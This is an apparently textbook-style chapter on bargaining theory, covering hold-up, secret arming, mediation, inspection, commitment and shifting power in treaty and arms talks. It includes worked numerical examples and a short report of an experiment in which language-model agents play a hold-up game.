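Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1, and the part that survives is worth 0.8 in the next period. In the middle of a long agreement, building a unit saves its owner 0.8 later, so the net cost is 0.2. If four countries are about to begin new talks, the owner keeps only a quarter of that saving, and the net cost is 0.8. Harstad concludes that quotas should be stricter in short agreements and towards the end of long ones, because strict quotas push countries to invest.

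Quotas can also stay in force until the countries agree on new ones, which turns investment into an advantage. In *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad, 2010), countries start with very strict quotas, invest, and then renegotiate to looser ones. A country with poor technology has to accept worse terms because it would find the old quotas painful, while a well-prepared country can wait. In an article from the University of Oslo, Harstad points to trade agreements as a model, since countries renegotiate these without letting them expire.

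The river example changes in the same way if an existing treaty already obliges North to close its factory. South then gets 1 whether or not new talks succeed. North gets −0.3 with its old plant and 0.1 with the new one, so its preparation is worth the full 0.4. This result holds only if North would comply with the old treaty after new talks failed, which Harstad's model assumes.

Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report on climate talks as real-world evidence of hold-up. Leaders who wanted concessions argued that countries such as Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. The report shows that less prepared countries use this argument, but not that Denmark got worse terms or that anyone invested less as a result. Harstad also points out that there are only two global cases to learn from, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

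He regards underinvestment as quite robust because it appears in Buchholz and Konrad's model and in Beccherle and Tirole's as well as his own. The three models differ in many details, but all assume that countries can see what the others have built and that they bargain knowing there will be no treaty if the talks fail. If either assumption is wrong, the agreement among the models gives little reason to expect underinvestment.

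### Committing to cuts in advance

A country that commits to large emissions cuts before treaty talks start, hoping to encourage an agreement, can make an efficient one less likely. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, find that this happens when the parties lack full information about what cuts would cost, because the commitment reduces what is left to gain from cooperation.

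Suppose, for example, that cutting emissions would cost North either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability, and that only North knows which. South makes one offer of payment for the cuts. If the cuts are worth 1.2 to South, its best offer is 0.6, which North will accept in either case. This leaves South with 0.6, while an offer of 0.2 would succeed only half the time and leave it with 0.5 on average. Now suppose that North has already committed to some easy cuts, and that the remaining ones would cost the same as before but are worth only 0.8 to South. An offer of 0.6 would leave South with 0.2, and an offer of 0.2 would leave it with 0.3 on average, so South makes the low offer. If North's cost is 0.6, it refuses, although a deal would have benefited both.

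In this result, the private information is about the cost of cuts. Brandt and Nannerup (2013) consider governments that also have private information about how much pollution harms them. They find that a country may have an incentive to invest too much in climate policy before an agreement, depending on which information is private.

### Hold-up between two AI agents

Hold-up theory assumes that parties look ahead and care only about their own payoffs, but people in experiments often don't. In an experiment published in 2011, Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had people play the supplier's game under several kinds of contract. Yao and colleagues repeated it in 2026 with two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, telling each to maximise profit for its side. The table gives the share of pairs in which the seller invested in adapting the product.

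| Terms | What happens after the seller decides whether to adapt | Theory | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Buyer offers a price | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Buyer offers a price, after both sides hear that $15,000 is usual | No investment | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale goes ahead at $15,000 | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Buyer may buy at $15,000, or there is no sale | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
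| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer another price | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

An option protects the seller because the buyer will pay $15,000 for a product worth $22,000 but not for one worth $10,000. The seller must therefore adapt the product to sell it, and earns $15,000 − $8,000 = $7,000. If the option is renegotiable, the buyer can let it lapse and offer almost nothing once the seller has paid for the adaptation. Two thirds of the human sellers adapted the product anyway, but none of the AI agents did. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract price gave people a sense of what each side was entitled to.

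The agents played 1,440 games. The seller agents invested in all 288 games with the ordinary option and in none of the others. Yao and colleagues also asked the buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted product worth $22,000, and none named a price above $1,000. Investment didn't change in a further set of games where the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit.

Yao and colleagues also changed the numbers to check whether the agents were repeating a textbook answer. In 48 games, the option price was low enough that the buyer would buy the product even without the adaptation. None of the sellers adapted it, which suggests that they were responding to the payoffs rather than applying a rule that options protect investment. In a separate game, the same models made the investment themselves and bargained with a pricing program. They invested when they could set the price,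 but never when the program set it.

This is weak evidence about states or firms. The agents knew all the payoffs and met only once, so they had no reputation to protect. A government that exploited a partner's investment might find nobody willing to invest the next time. People also run states and most firms, and people in the earlier experiment invested much more often than theory predicts. The study used only two main models, and the human results came from a laboratory experiment with different procedures. The study's results matter more directly to a firm that plans to let such agents negotiate for it.

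### A test for preparation

To tell whether preparation would help, North can ask what each side would get if the talks failed just after it had finished preparing. If V is the two sides' total payoff under an agreement, after the costs of complying, the Nash formula for North's payoff simplifies to ½(V + d_N − d_S). Preparation that costs k therefore changes North's net payoff by

½(ΔV + Δd_N − Δd_S) − k,

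where Δ stands for the change that the preparation causes. It raises North's leverage if it improves North's disagreement payoff by more than South's, and lowers it if South's improves by more. The table applies this to four cases, with North as the supplier in the last one.

| Preparation | ΔV | Δd_N | Δd_S | North's gain before paying k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising its weapons stock from 0.05 to 0.15, with D = 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
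| Cleaner plant, no treaty in force | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1 | −0.25 |
| Cleaner plant, old treaty requires closure | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Adapted equipment, in thousands of dollars | +12 | 0 | 0 | +6 |

The adapted equipment doesn't change leverage, and the supplier loses only because its gain of 6 is less than the cost of 8. The cleaner plant lowers North's leverage in one case and raises it in the other, so before deciding to build, North needs to know which rules would apply if there were no new deal. The outcome also depends on what South knows, since South may still pay 0.65 if it hasn't noticed the cleaner plant.

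## Hidden capability and uncertain strength

In arms talks too, each side usually knows its own strength better than the other does. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why two states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. If the issue can be divided, some division always leaves both better off than a war, and they could find it if each told the other what it knew.

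Rival states often don't reveal their true strength, because each wants good terms. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it if revealing it would help the rival prepare or make the state look like the aggressor. A strong state can't prove its strength just by announcing it, because a weak state would also claim to be strong. A claim is credible only if a weaker state would not want to make it, usually because making it is expensive or risky. Building weapons, mobilising troops and staking a leader's reputation at home can all make a claim credible. But they can also make war more likely, since a strong state may prove its strength by taking a risk that a weak one would avoid.

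Fearon's example of hidden strength is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. His estimate was better informed, because Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian forces in the region, while few outsiders knew how good the reformed Japanese army was. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, but Russia conceded little because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not easily correct this mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

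### What to offer when strength is unknown

Suppose the treaty is again worth 1, and the two sides get 0.8 in total if talks fail. If North is strong, it gets 0.6 and South gets 0.2. If North is weak, it gets 0.2 and South gets 0.6. North knows whether it is strong, but South does not. South makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

As in the talks over emissions cuts, South has to choose between a low offer (0.2), which only a weak North will accept, and a high one (0.6), which North will accept whether it is weak or strong.

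- The high offer always succeeds and leaves South with 0.4.
- The low offer leaves South with 0.8 if North is weak. If North is strong, the talks fail and South gets 0.2. With q as the chance that North is strong, South gets 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q on average.

The low offer is better for South when q is below 2/3. If q is one half, South gets 0.5 on average from the low offer and only 0.4 from the high one. So South makes the low offer, even though it knows the talks will fail half the time.

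Fearon shows that this choice between better terms and a lower risk of refusal arises under very broad conditions. South could face it even if both sides agreed on who would win a war, since South might still not know how much North minds the losses from fighting.

### Building in secret

Now suppose North starts out weak and decides whether to become strong, at a cost of 0.1, before South makes its offer. South cannot see North's choice.

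In equilibrium, neither side's choice is predictable. If South expected North to build, it would offer 0.6, and North could accept the same offer while staying weak, keeping the 0.1 that building would use up. If South expected North to stay weak, it would offer 0.2, and North would do better to build and refuse the offer, which would leave it with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

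1. North nets 0.5 if it builds, whatever South offers. If it stays weak, it gets 0.6 from a high offer and 0.2 from a low one. If h is the chance of a high offer, staying weak is equally good when 0.2 + 0.4h = 0.5, so h = 0.75.
2. South finds its two offers equally good when the chance that North is strong is 2/3. North therefore builds with probability 2/3.
3. The talks fail if North has built and South makes the low offer. The chance of this is 2/3 × 1/4, or one in six.

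On average, North nets 0.5 and South gets 0.4, so together they lose 0.1 of the treaty's value. Of that loss, 0.067 comes from North's spending on weapons (2/3 × 0.1) and 0.033 from failed talks (1/6 × 0.2).

If South could see what North builds, North would always build, because it would net 0.5 instead of 0.2. South would offer 0.6 and keep 0.4, and the talks would never fail. Both payoffs are the same as when North builds in secret, so secrecy gives North no extra leverage in this example. It lets North spend less on weapons on average, but losses from failed talks cancel the saving.

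This is a case of the more general model in Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues' *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2019). They note that the probabilities can arise without a government tossing a coin. The same pattern appears if each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs. North could also produce its probability by funding a research programme with a two-thirds chance of success.

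### Why dearer weapons can make talks fail more often

The next table repeats the calculation for other costs of building.

| Cost of building | Chance that North builds | Chance of a high offer | Chance that talks fail | North's net payoff | South's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
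| Above 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Up to a cost of 0.4, a higher cost doesn't change how likely North is to build. North's chance of building has to leave South indifferent between the two offers, and what South gets from each offer doesn't depend on North's cost. But when building costs more, South can make the low offer more often before building becomes North's better choice, so more talks fail. Above 0.4, building isn't worthwhile for North even if South always makes the low offer. South then knows that North is weak and offers 0.2, which North accepts.

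Suppose South could use export controls to make North's weapons more expensive. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the chance of failure and gain South nothing, but raising it above 0.4 would double South's payoff.

Meirowitz and colleagues use the model to study outside intervention and find that aid which makes war less destructive also makes it more likely. In the example, with a building cost of 0.1, the chance that talks fail would rise from 16.7 to 18.2 percent if failure left 0.9 instead of 0.8, divided in the same proportions. Help that only a well-armed party can use makes war less likely, because the other side becomes more cautious about making a low offer.

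Meirowitz and colleagues also suggest that Taiwan's discounted purchases of American weapons can be a force for peace, since cheap arms lead to more generous offers. This conclusion seems too strong, because China could respond with more weapons of its own, while South in the model can neither arm nor strike a suspected builder before the talks. The results depend less on the assumption that North is either weak or strong. When Meirowitz and colleagues allow many levels of arms, the average payoffs stay the same. They prove that the results on failed talks also hold if costs and benefits rise linearly, and they have numerical evidence for a family of other cases.

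### Uncertainty that the parties create

In the hidden-building example, North starts with nothing to hide, and South becomes uncertain only because North has a reason to be unpredictable. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) finds the same in a large class of models where two states begin with no private information, invest in their forces and then bargain. Each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori suggest that this explains why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

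Hidden weapons also make poor deterrents. The deterrents in Jackson and Morelli's model could prevent attacks because everyone could see them. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) point out that if both sides were sure of avoiding a fight, each would secretly save money by not arming. Hidden arming can therefore continue only if talks sometimes fail.

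In the example with a cost of 0.1, the same preparations and the same odds produce an agreement five times out of six. A historian who studied only the case without an agreement would find nothing special about it. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) develops this point into a reply to Fearon, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. On this view, North may be able to use a theory of hidden capability to judge how risky a secret programme is, but not to predict whether the next round of talks will fail.

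### When secrecy cures hold-up

Secrecy sometimes prevents waste. Suppose a machine is worth $10,000 to a buyer, but would be worth $22,000 if the buyer spent $8,000 training its staff. Only the seller names prices, and an unsold machine is worth nothing to the seller.

If the seller can see the training, the result is the same hold-up as with the adapted equipment. The buyer doesn't train, and the seller gets $10,000.

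Hiding the training doesn't help the buyer if the seller can make only one offer. As in the hidden-building example, both sides randomize. The buyer trains with probability 5/11, and the seller asks $10,000 two thirds of the time and $22,000 otherwise. On average, the seller still gets only $10,000 and the buyer nets nothing. The sale falls through 18 percent of the time.

*Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (Gul, 2001) shows that this changes when the seller can make repeated offers in quick succession. After a refusal, the seller wants to try a lower price, because the buyer who refused may be untrained. A trained buyer knows this and can hold out for a discount. When the time between offers is very short, the buyer almost always trains, and the sale happens almost immediately. The average price is then close to $14,000, which leaves the buyer just enough to cover the cost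 of training.

Secrecy removes the underinvestment, but the seller receives the whole gain. Before training, the buyer can expect to get nothing, just as it would without training. The result also depends on the seller being unable to commit to its first price. If North's investment is useful only under a treaty, North may therefore be more willing to invest when South can neither see the investment nor make a final offer. That would make a treaty more valuable but would not necessarily give North better terms.

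### How peace talks can lead to more arming

Hidden strength makes talks fail, so one possible remedy is for the two sides to meet beforehand and tell each other how strong they are. Meirowitz and colleagues compare such direct talks with mediation in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*. In their model, either side can arm in secret. Each then demands a share of what the treaty divides, and they fight if the demands add up to more than the whole.

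Suppose that arming lowers a side's payoff by 0.06. If an armed side fights an unarmed one, the armed side gets 0.6 and the unarmed side 0.2, while two equally strong sides get 0.4 each from a fight. If the sides don't talk before making their demands, each arms with probability 0.4. An armed side demands 0.6 and an unarmed side 0.4, so they fight only if both have armed, which happens 16 percent of the time. Two unarmed sides split the remaining 0.2 and get 0.5 each. Before subtracting the 0.06, an armed side gets 0.52 on average and an unarmed one 0.46, so the advantage of being armed exactly offsets the loss from arming.

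If the two sides can talk first and both say they are armed, they can agree to split the treaty evenly one time in six. They can't do this more often, because an unarmed side would then do better to claim it was armed. If each side still arms with probability 0.4, the chance of a fight falls from 16 to about 13 percent. But this also makes being armed less dangerous. An armed side now gets about 0.527 on average, while an unarmed one still gets 0.46. Arming therefore gains a side almost 0.067 and costs only 0.06, which gives each side a reason to arm more often.

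In a 2013 version of the paper, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues find that this ends with both sides certain to arm and then fight. That extreme outcome depends partly on which of the game's many equilibria the two sides settle on. In the published version, direct talks also lead to more arming and more war, as long as the cost of arming is neither too low nor too high.

A mediator can do better even if it has no information of its own and cannot enforce a settlement. It privately asks each side whether that side has armed, then proposes a division. With the same numbers, the best mediator would do the following:

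- If neither side has armed, it proposes an even split.
- If only one side has armed, it usually proposes 0.6 for that side and 0.4 for the other, but one time in ten it proposes an even split.
- If both have armed, it proposes an even split 17.5 percent of the time and otherwise lets them fight.

An armed side that hears a proposal for an even split cannot tell whether its opponent is armed, and under these rules the two possibilities are equally likely. Fighting would bring 0.5 on average (0.4 against an armed opponent and 0.6 against an unarmed one), so the armed side is willing to accept the even split. Being armed is therefore worth less than in direct talks. Each side arms with probability 0.36, and the chance of a fight is about 11 percent.

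This mediator tries only to settle the current dispute, after both sides have decided whether to arm. Even so, Meirowitz and colleagues prove that nobody could reduce arming further without extra information or money to offer the parties. But the mediator has to be willing to let two armed sides fight more than 80 percent of the time, and to refuse to try again after either side rejects a proposal. A real mediator would presumably want to prevent the war, and might find this hard.

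The 2013 version also reports that, in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003, governments that only negotiated directly had armies of about 274,000 on average, compared with about 124,000 for those that used a mediator. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since governments with large armies may be less willing to accept a mediator.

### When more information makes things worse

With full information about North's strength, South would always make an offer that North accepts. But better intelligence doesn't always make failure less likely if it is still imperfect. A chapter of Balsgaard (2016), *Arms Races and War*, written with Thomas Jensen, models a state that makes a final offer after receiving an imperfect signal of how willing the other is to fight. In this model, a more accurate signal can sometimes make war more likely.

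The earlier numbers show one way this can happen. Suppose that North's strength is fixed and that North has a 70 percent chance of being strong. This is above two thirds, so South makes the high offer and the talks never fail. Now South gets a spy's report that is correct 60 percent of the time. If the report describes North as weak, the chance that North is strong falls to about 61 percent, and South switches to the low offer. The talks now fail 28 percent of the time overall. South still prefers to have the report, because South's average payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.416. The talks fail 14 percent of the time if the report is correct 80 percent of the time, and never if it is always correct.

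In their paper on intervention, Meirowitz and colleagues add inspections that may reveal whether the weaker party has armed. In the example where North can build in secret for 0.1, suppose an inspection has a 10 percent chance of exposing its choice. If North is exposed as weak, it gets only 0.2. To keep North indifferent between building and not building, South has to make the high offer 83 percent of the time, instead of 75, when the inspection reveals nothing. The chance of failure falls from one in six to one in ten, but North is just as likely to build as before.

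Meirowitz and colleagues state that inspections leave the chance of building unchanged, however reliable they are. In the example, this is true only while the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. Above that, a weak North is likely enough to be found out that it does better to always build. The talks then never fail, but South's payoff returns to 0.4. These inspections only show South whether North is weak or strong. Inspections that enforce a limit on weapons could affect North's decision very differently, because North would then lose something by building.

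### What a visible build-up reveals

Even when South can count North's weapons, it may not know why North built them. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asks when a build-up should make other states more afraid. In his model, a state may be greedy or want only security, and its rival doesn't know which. Security-seeking states also differ in how much they fear the other side.

A build-up is a reason for alarm if a greedy state would be more likely to build than one that only wants security. Suppose South thinks there is a 30 percent chance that North is greedy. A greedy North would build 90 percent of the time, and one that only wants security would build 30 percent of the time. If North builds, South's estimate rises to 56 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 6 percent. But if a North that only wants security is so frightened that it would also build 90 percent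 of the time, South learns nothing about North's aims from whether it builds.

South therefore has to judge how frightened North is, which depends on what North believes about South. If South is confident that North sees it as harmless, South will struggle to think of an innocent reason for North's new weapons. Kydd shows that such growing suspicion can be entirely rational, though earlier writers often blamed it on psychological bias.

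A state can also show peaceful intentions by not building. Kydd finds that weak states are among the most likely to do this, as are states for which an arms race or a war would be especially damaging. The restraint is convincing only if it involves some risk, because a greedy state would also readily give up something with no military value. But a very large concession may be too dangerous for a state that wants security. Words alone are even less useful. Kydd mentions a newspaper interview in which the German kaiser claimed that his navy was meant for use against Japan, which only made relations with Britain worse.

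Restraint may also fail to reassure a rival that is afraid. In an earlier game by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, even a small chance that the other side is aggressive can push two peaceful states into an arms race, because each fears being left behind. Balsgaard repeats the game over many periods, so each state must also consider whether arming would provoke the other. This makes peace easier to maintain. But if more states are pacifists that would never arm, aggressive states have less to fear from arming, and cooperation becomes less likely. Restraint may therefore work better if North makes clear that it would build if South did.

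If North builds weapons visibly before talks, South may make a better offer, but it may also conclude that North is dangerous. South could then build more weapons itself or decide that no treaty with North would be safe.

### Ambiguity and inspection

South's uncertainty is most useful to North when North is weak. In the hidden-building example with a cost of 0.1, a North that has built nothing still receives the high offer three times out of four. A strong North ends up with 0.6 whether South makes the high offer or the talks fail, so it would gain nothing by proving its strength.

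Baliga and Sjöström (2008) examine deliberate uncertainty of this kind in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*. A small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction can keep a larger power guessing by refusing inspections. They find that this ambiguity can substitute for weapons, because the larger power may hesitate to attack even if the small power has none. The small power then has less reason to start a weapons programme. However, the larger power may also attack because it wrongly suspects that the weapons exist. The small power can sometimes prevent this by making statements that, though unverifiable, lead to inspections when they are most needed.

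A state that would gain from proving its capabilities may still refuse to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to assure the other side that a state is complying may also expose weaknesses the other side could exploit in a war.

Suppose that North is strong and that the parties will split the surplus evenly once inspectors have confirmed it. North would get 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. But South might also learn from the inspectors' findings how to counter some of North's weapons, which would shift part of the remaining 0.8 from North to South if the treaty collapsed. If the shift is 0.05, North gets 0.65 from the treaty, still more than the 0.6 it could get by keeping its secrets and having no treaty. If the shift is 0.15, North gets only 0.55 and refuses the inspections.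 In this example, North gains from the treaty only if the shift is less than 0.1, its half of the surplus.

The problem is smaller when inspectors can check compliance without learning much else. They may be able to count North's launchers by satellite without learning how to defeat them. But to check a limit on the quality of guidance software, they might have to study the software itself, which could reveal more than whether it meets the limit. The same could happen when outsiders evaluate an unreleased AI model.

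Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this conflict in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. The cases differ enough to suggest that the problem is not limited to nuclear weapons or to one pair of rivals. It is harder to tell how often these states would have agreed on limits if inspection had been safe, because they also had other reasons to distrust each other.

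## What each side can and cannot commit to

Inspectors can tell South what North has built, but not what North will do with it. North may insist on 60 percent of the gains, promise not to reopen the treaty once North is stronger, or offer to scrap a new weapon in return for concessions. Each statement matters only if South believes it. A larger arsenal may make North's demand more believable, but its promise not to reopen the treaty less believable.

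### Holding to a demand

Schelling imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. If each side knows the least the other would accept, whoever speaks first can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and win. But if they bargain by letter and a signature binds the sender at once, one side may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to conflicting offers, and there is no deal, even though both wanted one.

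Real commitments are rarely this firm. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that they cannot settle for less, and governments make public statements that leave no room for concessions. Schelling noted that neither side can be quite sure how strong such a commitment is. He also thought a principle was easier to defend than a bare number, because a number could always be slightly lower.

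Crawford (1982) modelled this uncertainty in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Both sides make demands, and each then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. The talks can fail. Dutta (2011) notes in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that, surprisingly, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure when large losses from backing down are unlikely.

A simplified example shows why weak commitments can be dangerous. Suppose the treaty is worth 1, and without commitments the two sides would split it evenly. Either side can try to bind itself to a demand of 0.55. If only one attempt works, that side gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.45. If both work, the talks fail and each side gets 0.4.

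When each attempt to commit has a 40 percent chance of working, North does better by trying, whether or not South tries. If South tries, North gets 0.484 on average by trying too and 0.48 by holding back. If South doesn't try, North gets 0.52 by trying and 0.5 by holding back. The same is true for South, so both try, and the talks fail 16 percent of the time. When the chance is 80 percent, North does better by holding back if it expects South to try (0.46 against 0.436). One side can then commit while the other gives way, and the talks succeed.

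The harm from failed talks also matters. If failure left each side with only 0.2, both would always try to commit only when an attempt had less than a one-in-six chance of working. Weapons that make failure worse for everyone can therefore discourage this kind of brinkmanship, though any failure that still occurs does more damage. Familiarity may also help. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, in a model where they lose something by backing down.

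### A reputation for obstinacy

A side may not need a binding device if the other side thinks it might be obstinate. In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), each side has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always demands the same share and never accepts less. A reasonable side can pretend to be obstinate. After both sides have stated their demands, each waits for the other to give in.

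Suppose that North demands 0.7 of the treaty and South 0.6, and that each month of delay reduces each side's payoff by 10 percent. South could take 0.3 by giving in, so it would lose about 0.03 by waiting a month. It would gain another 0.3 if North gave in instead. South is therefore just willing to wait if North gives in at a rate of 10 percent a month. North could take 0.4 by giving in, so by the same calculation it is just willing to wait if South gives in at a rate of about 13 percent a month.

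The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If each side starts with a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, South would need about 22 months of holding out to make it certain, and North about 30. But a reasonable North would give in immediately once South was certain to be obstinate, so a reasonable South would stop conceding shortly before then and wait for North to give in. Abreu and Gul show that both sides must therefore reach certainty at the same moment. North makes up for building its reputation more slowly by giving in at the very start 53 percent of the time.

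North is in the weaker position because it asked for more, and the rarer obstinacy is, the more likely North is to give in at once. It does so 82 percent of the time when the starting chance that a side is obstinate is one in a thousand, and 97 percent of the time when it is one in a million. As that chance approaches zero, the delay disappears, and if the sides can imitate many different obstinate demands, their shares depend only on their patience. Two equally patient sides split the treaty evenly, while a side that is twice as patient gets two thirds.

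Capability helps a side in this contest if it reduces what that side loses by waiting, as coal stocks did for the British government. If North had reserves that cut its losses from delay to 5 percent a month, South would be the one under pressure. With the same demands and a 5 percent chance of obstinacy on each side, South would give in at once 63 percent of the time.

### Secret improvements and stubborn bargainers

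The prospect of such a contest can also discourage useful preparation. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023), a seller decides in secret whether to adopt a technology that lowers his production cost. The buyer then offers a price, which the seller either accepts or rejects by demanding more. If he demands more, each waits for the other to give in. North would be in the seller's position if it could secretly make it easier for itself to comply with a treaty.

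Suppose the good is worth 1 to the buyer and costs 0.7 to produce with the old technology or 0.2 with the new one. Adopting the new technology costs 0.3 and saves 0.5, so it is worth doing. When obstinacy is very rare, the buyer chooses between two offers.

- At 0.85, a seller with either technology accepts immediately. The new technology then raises the seller's payoff by the full 0.5.
- At 0.60, a seller with the new technology accepts. One with the old technology would lose money at that price, so he can credibly refuse forever. He demands the whole 1, and the buyer gives in only after a delay that halves the value of the sale. The new technology then raises the seller's payoff by only 0.25, from 0.15 to 0.40.

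If the buyer always offered 0.85, the seller would always adopt, and the buyer would do better to offer 0.60. But if the buyer always offered 0.60, the seller would never adopt. In equilibrium, the buyer offers 0.85 one time in five, and the seller adopts 37.5 percent of the time. Each nets 0.15, the same as without the new technology.

The seller would be more likely to adopt a smaller improvement with the same ratio of cost to benefit. If the new technology cut the production cost only from 0.7 to 0.6 and cost 0.06 to adopt, the seller would almost always adopt it, because a low offer would save the buyer too little to be worth the risk of delay.

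In Gul's model, secrecy solved the hold-up problem because the seller could not stick to a first price and soon offered a lower one. Pei and Vairo show that the problem returns for large improvements when bargainers fear that changing an offer will make them lose their reputation for firmness. Their result requires some chance that the seller will stubbornly demand everything. They note that Jack Fanning found no delay in a 2023 model that ruled this out. They mention pest-resistant cotton in Pakistan's Punjab as a possible real case, since only 62 percent of major landholding households had adopted it. This example is suggestive at best, because lack of credit could also have held farmers back.

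### How building binds the builder

Economists often distinguish two ways to make a threat believable. A state can spend money it won't get back, which shows that it cares about the issue, or it can make backing down more painful than carrying out the threat. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising an army does both. The state loses the money whatever happens, and the army improves its chances in a war, which changes what it will want to do later.

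In one of Slantchev's examples, North holds territory worth 0.6 to it and 0.5 to South. Fighting would reduce North's payoff by 0.2 and South's by only 0.01, not counting the expense of mobilising. Before mobilising, North would rather give up the territory than fight, because even its best war plan would leave it with a payoff of −0.02.

North nevertheless keeps the territory by spending 0.37 on its army. After that, giving up would leave North with −0.37, while fighting would leave it with about −0.05. South backs down because it can see that North would now fight, and the army is large enough to make war unattractive to South. North ends up with 0.6 − 0.37 = 0.23.

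This works less well when North doesn't know how much South values the territory. If any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, North does best to spend 0.25, and the outcome depends on how much South actually values it.

| Value of the territory to South | What South does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Stays out | North keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | Mobilises just enough for the war it wants to fight | War |
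| Above 0.55 | Spends 0.50 on mobilising | North gives up |

War breaks out 19 percent of the time. When it does, both threats are credible and both sides know it. North has spent too much to back down but too little to make South back down. Slantchev points out that forces can be larger when peace holds than when war breaks out, since either a force of 0.37 from North or one of 0.50 from South is enough to make the other side yield.

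North doesn't always defend more firmly against a weaker opponent. If war would cost South 0.35, North spends only 0.07 on its army and gives up the territory two thirds of the time, sometimes when South is bluffing. North still does better on average, getting 0.13 instead of 0.02, because it saves so much on its army.

In Slantchev's model, states can only fight or give up everything, so the war in the middle row might not happen if they could divide the territory. He acknowledges that the model doesn't explain why states that know each other's position fail to compromise. The example better supports the narrower point that building can commit North to a fight it would otherwise avoid. Building has this effect only if the capability is useful when talks fail. A monument that cost the same would show that North had money to spare, but it would not change North's choice between fighting and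 giving up.

### Promising not to use strength later

The strength that helps North hold out for good terms now may also let it demand better terms later. If South expects this, it may act before North becomes too strong.

Suppose North and South share a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period, and a benefit next period is worth 0.9 as much as the same benefit now. The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. South can secure 60 percent of it, worth 6, by acting now, perhaps by destroying North's factory. If South waits, North will be stronger from the next period on.

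1. Suppose that North will then be able to force a 70 percent share. The most North can offer South for waiting is the whole of this period's benefit. South would get 1 now and 30 percent afterwards, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. This is less than 6, so South acts.
2. If North will be able to force only 40 percent, South could get up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 by waiting. North can therefore offer enough to make South wait.

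South acts if it expects North's future share to exceed about 44 percent. North might promise to take no more than that once it could take 70 percent, but South has no reason to believe the promise. Neither side has any secrets in this example. South acts because North cannot commit now to what it will take later, even if both would prefer a lasting compromise to the destruction that acting would cause.

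Robert Powell generalized this reasoning in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). In the example, his condition adds what South can secure now to the present value of what North will be able to secure later. If the total exceeds the 10 there is to divide, no deal can satisfy both. With a future share of 70 percent, the total is 6 + 0.9 × 7 = 12.3, which is too much. With 40 percent, it is 9.6, which is within the limit. Powell later found the same mechanism in surprise attacks. If each side could secure 5.5 by striking first, the total would be 11, and no division of the 10 would remove the incentive to strike for both sides.

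The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose that acting would leave North with 20 percent and destroy the remaining 20, and that the share North can secure then rises by 10 percentage points each period until it reaches 70 percent, while South's falls by the same amount. The sum is 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 at the first step and stays below 10 at every later one. At each step there is a deal that South prefers to acting, even though North ends up just as strong as after a sudden jump.

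A concession can itself shift the balance of power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers disputes over things that make their owner stronger in later talks. South might be able to cede farmland a little at a time, watching how North behaves, but it cannot do this with a single mountain pass or the only factory that makes an essential component. Handing over either one may strengthen North so much that South would rather fight, even if the object is worth little in itself.

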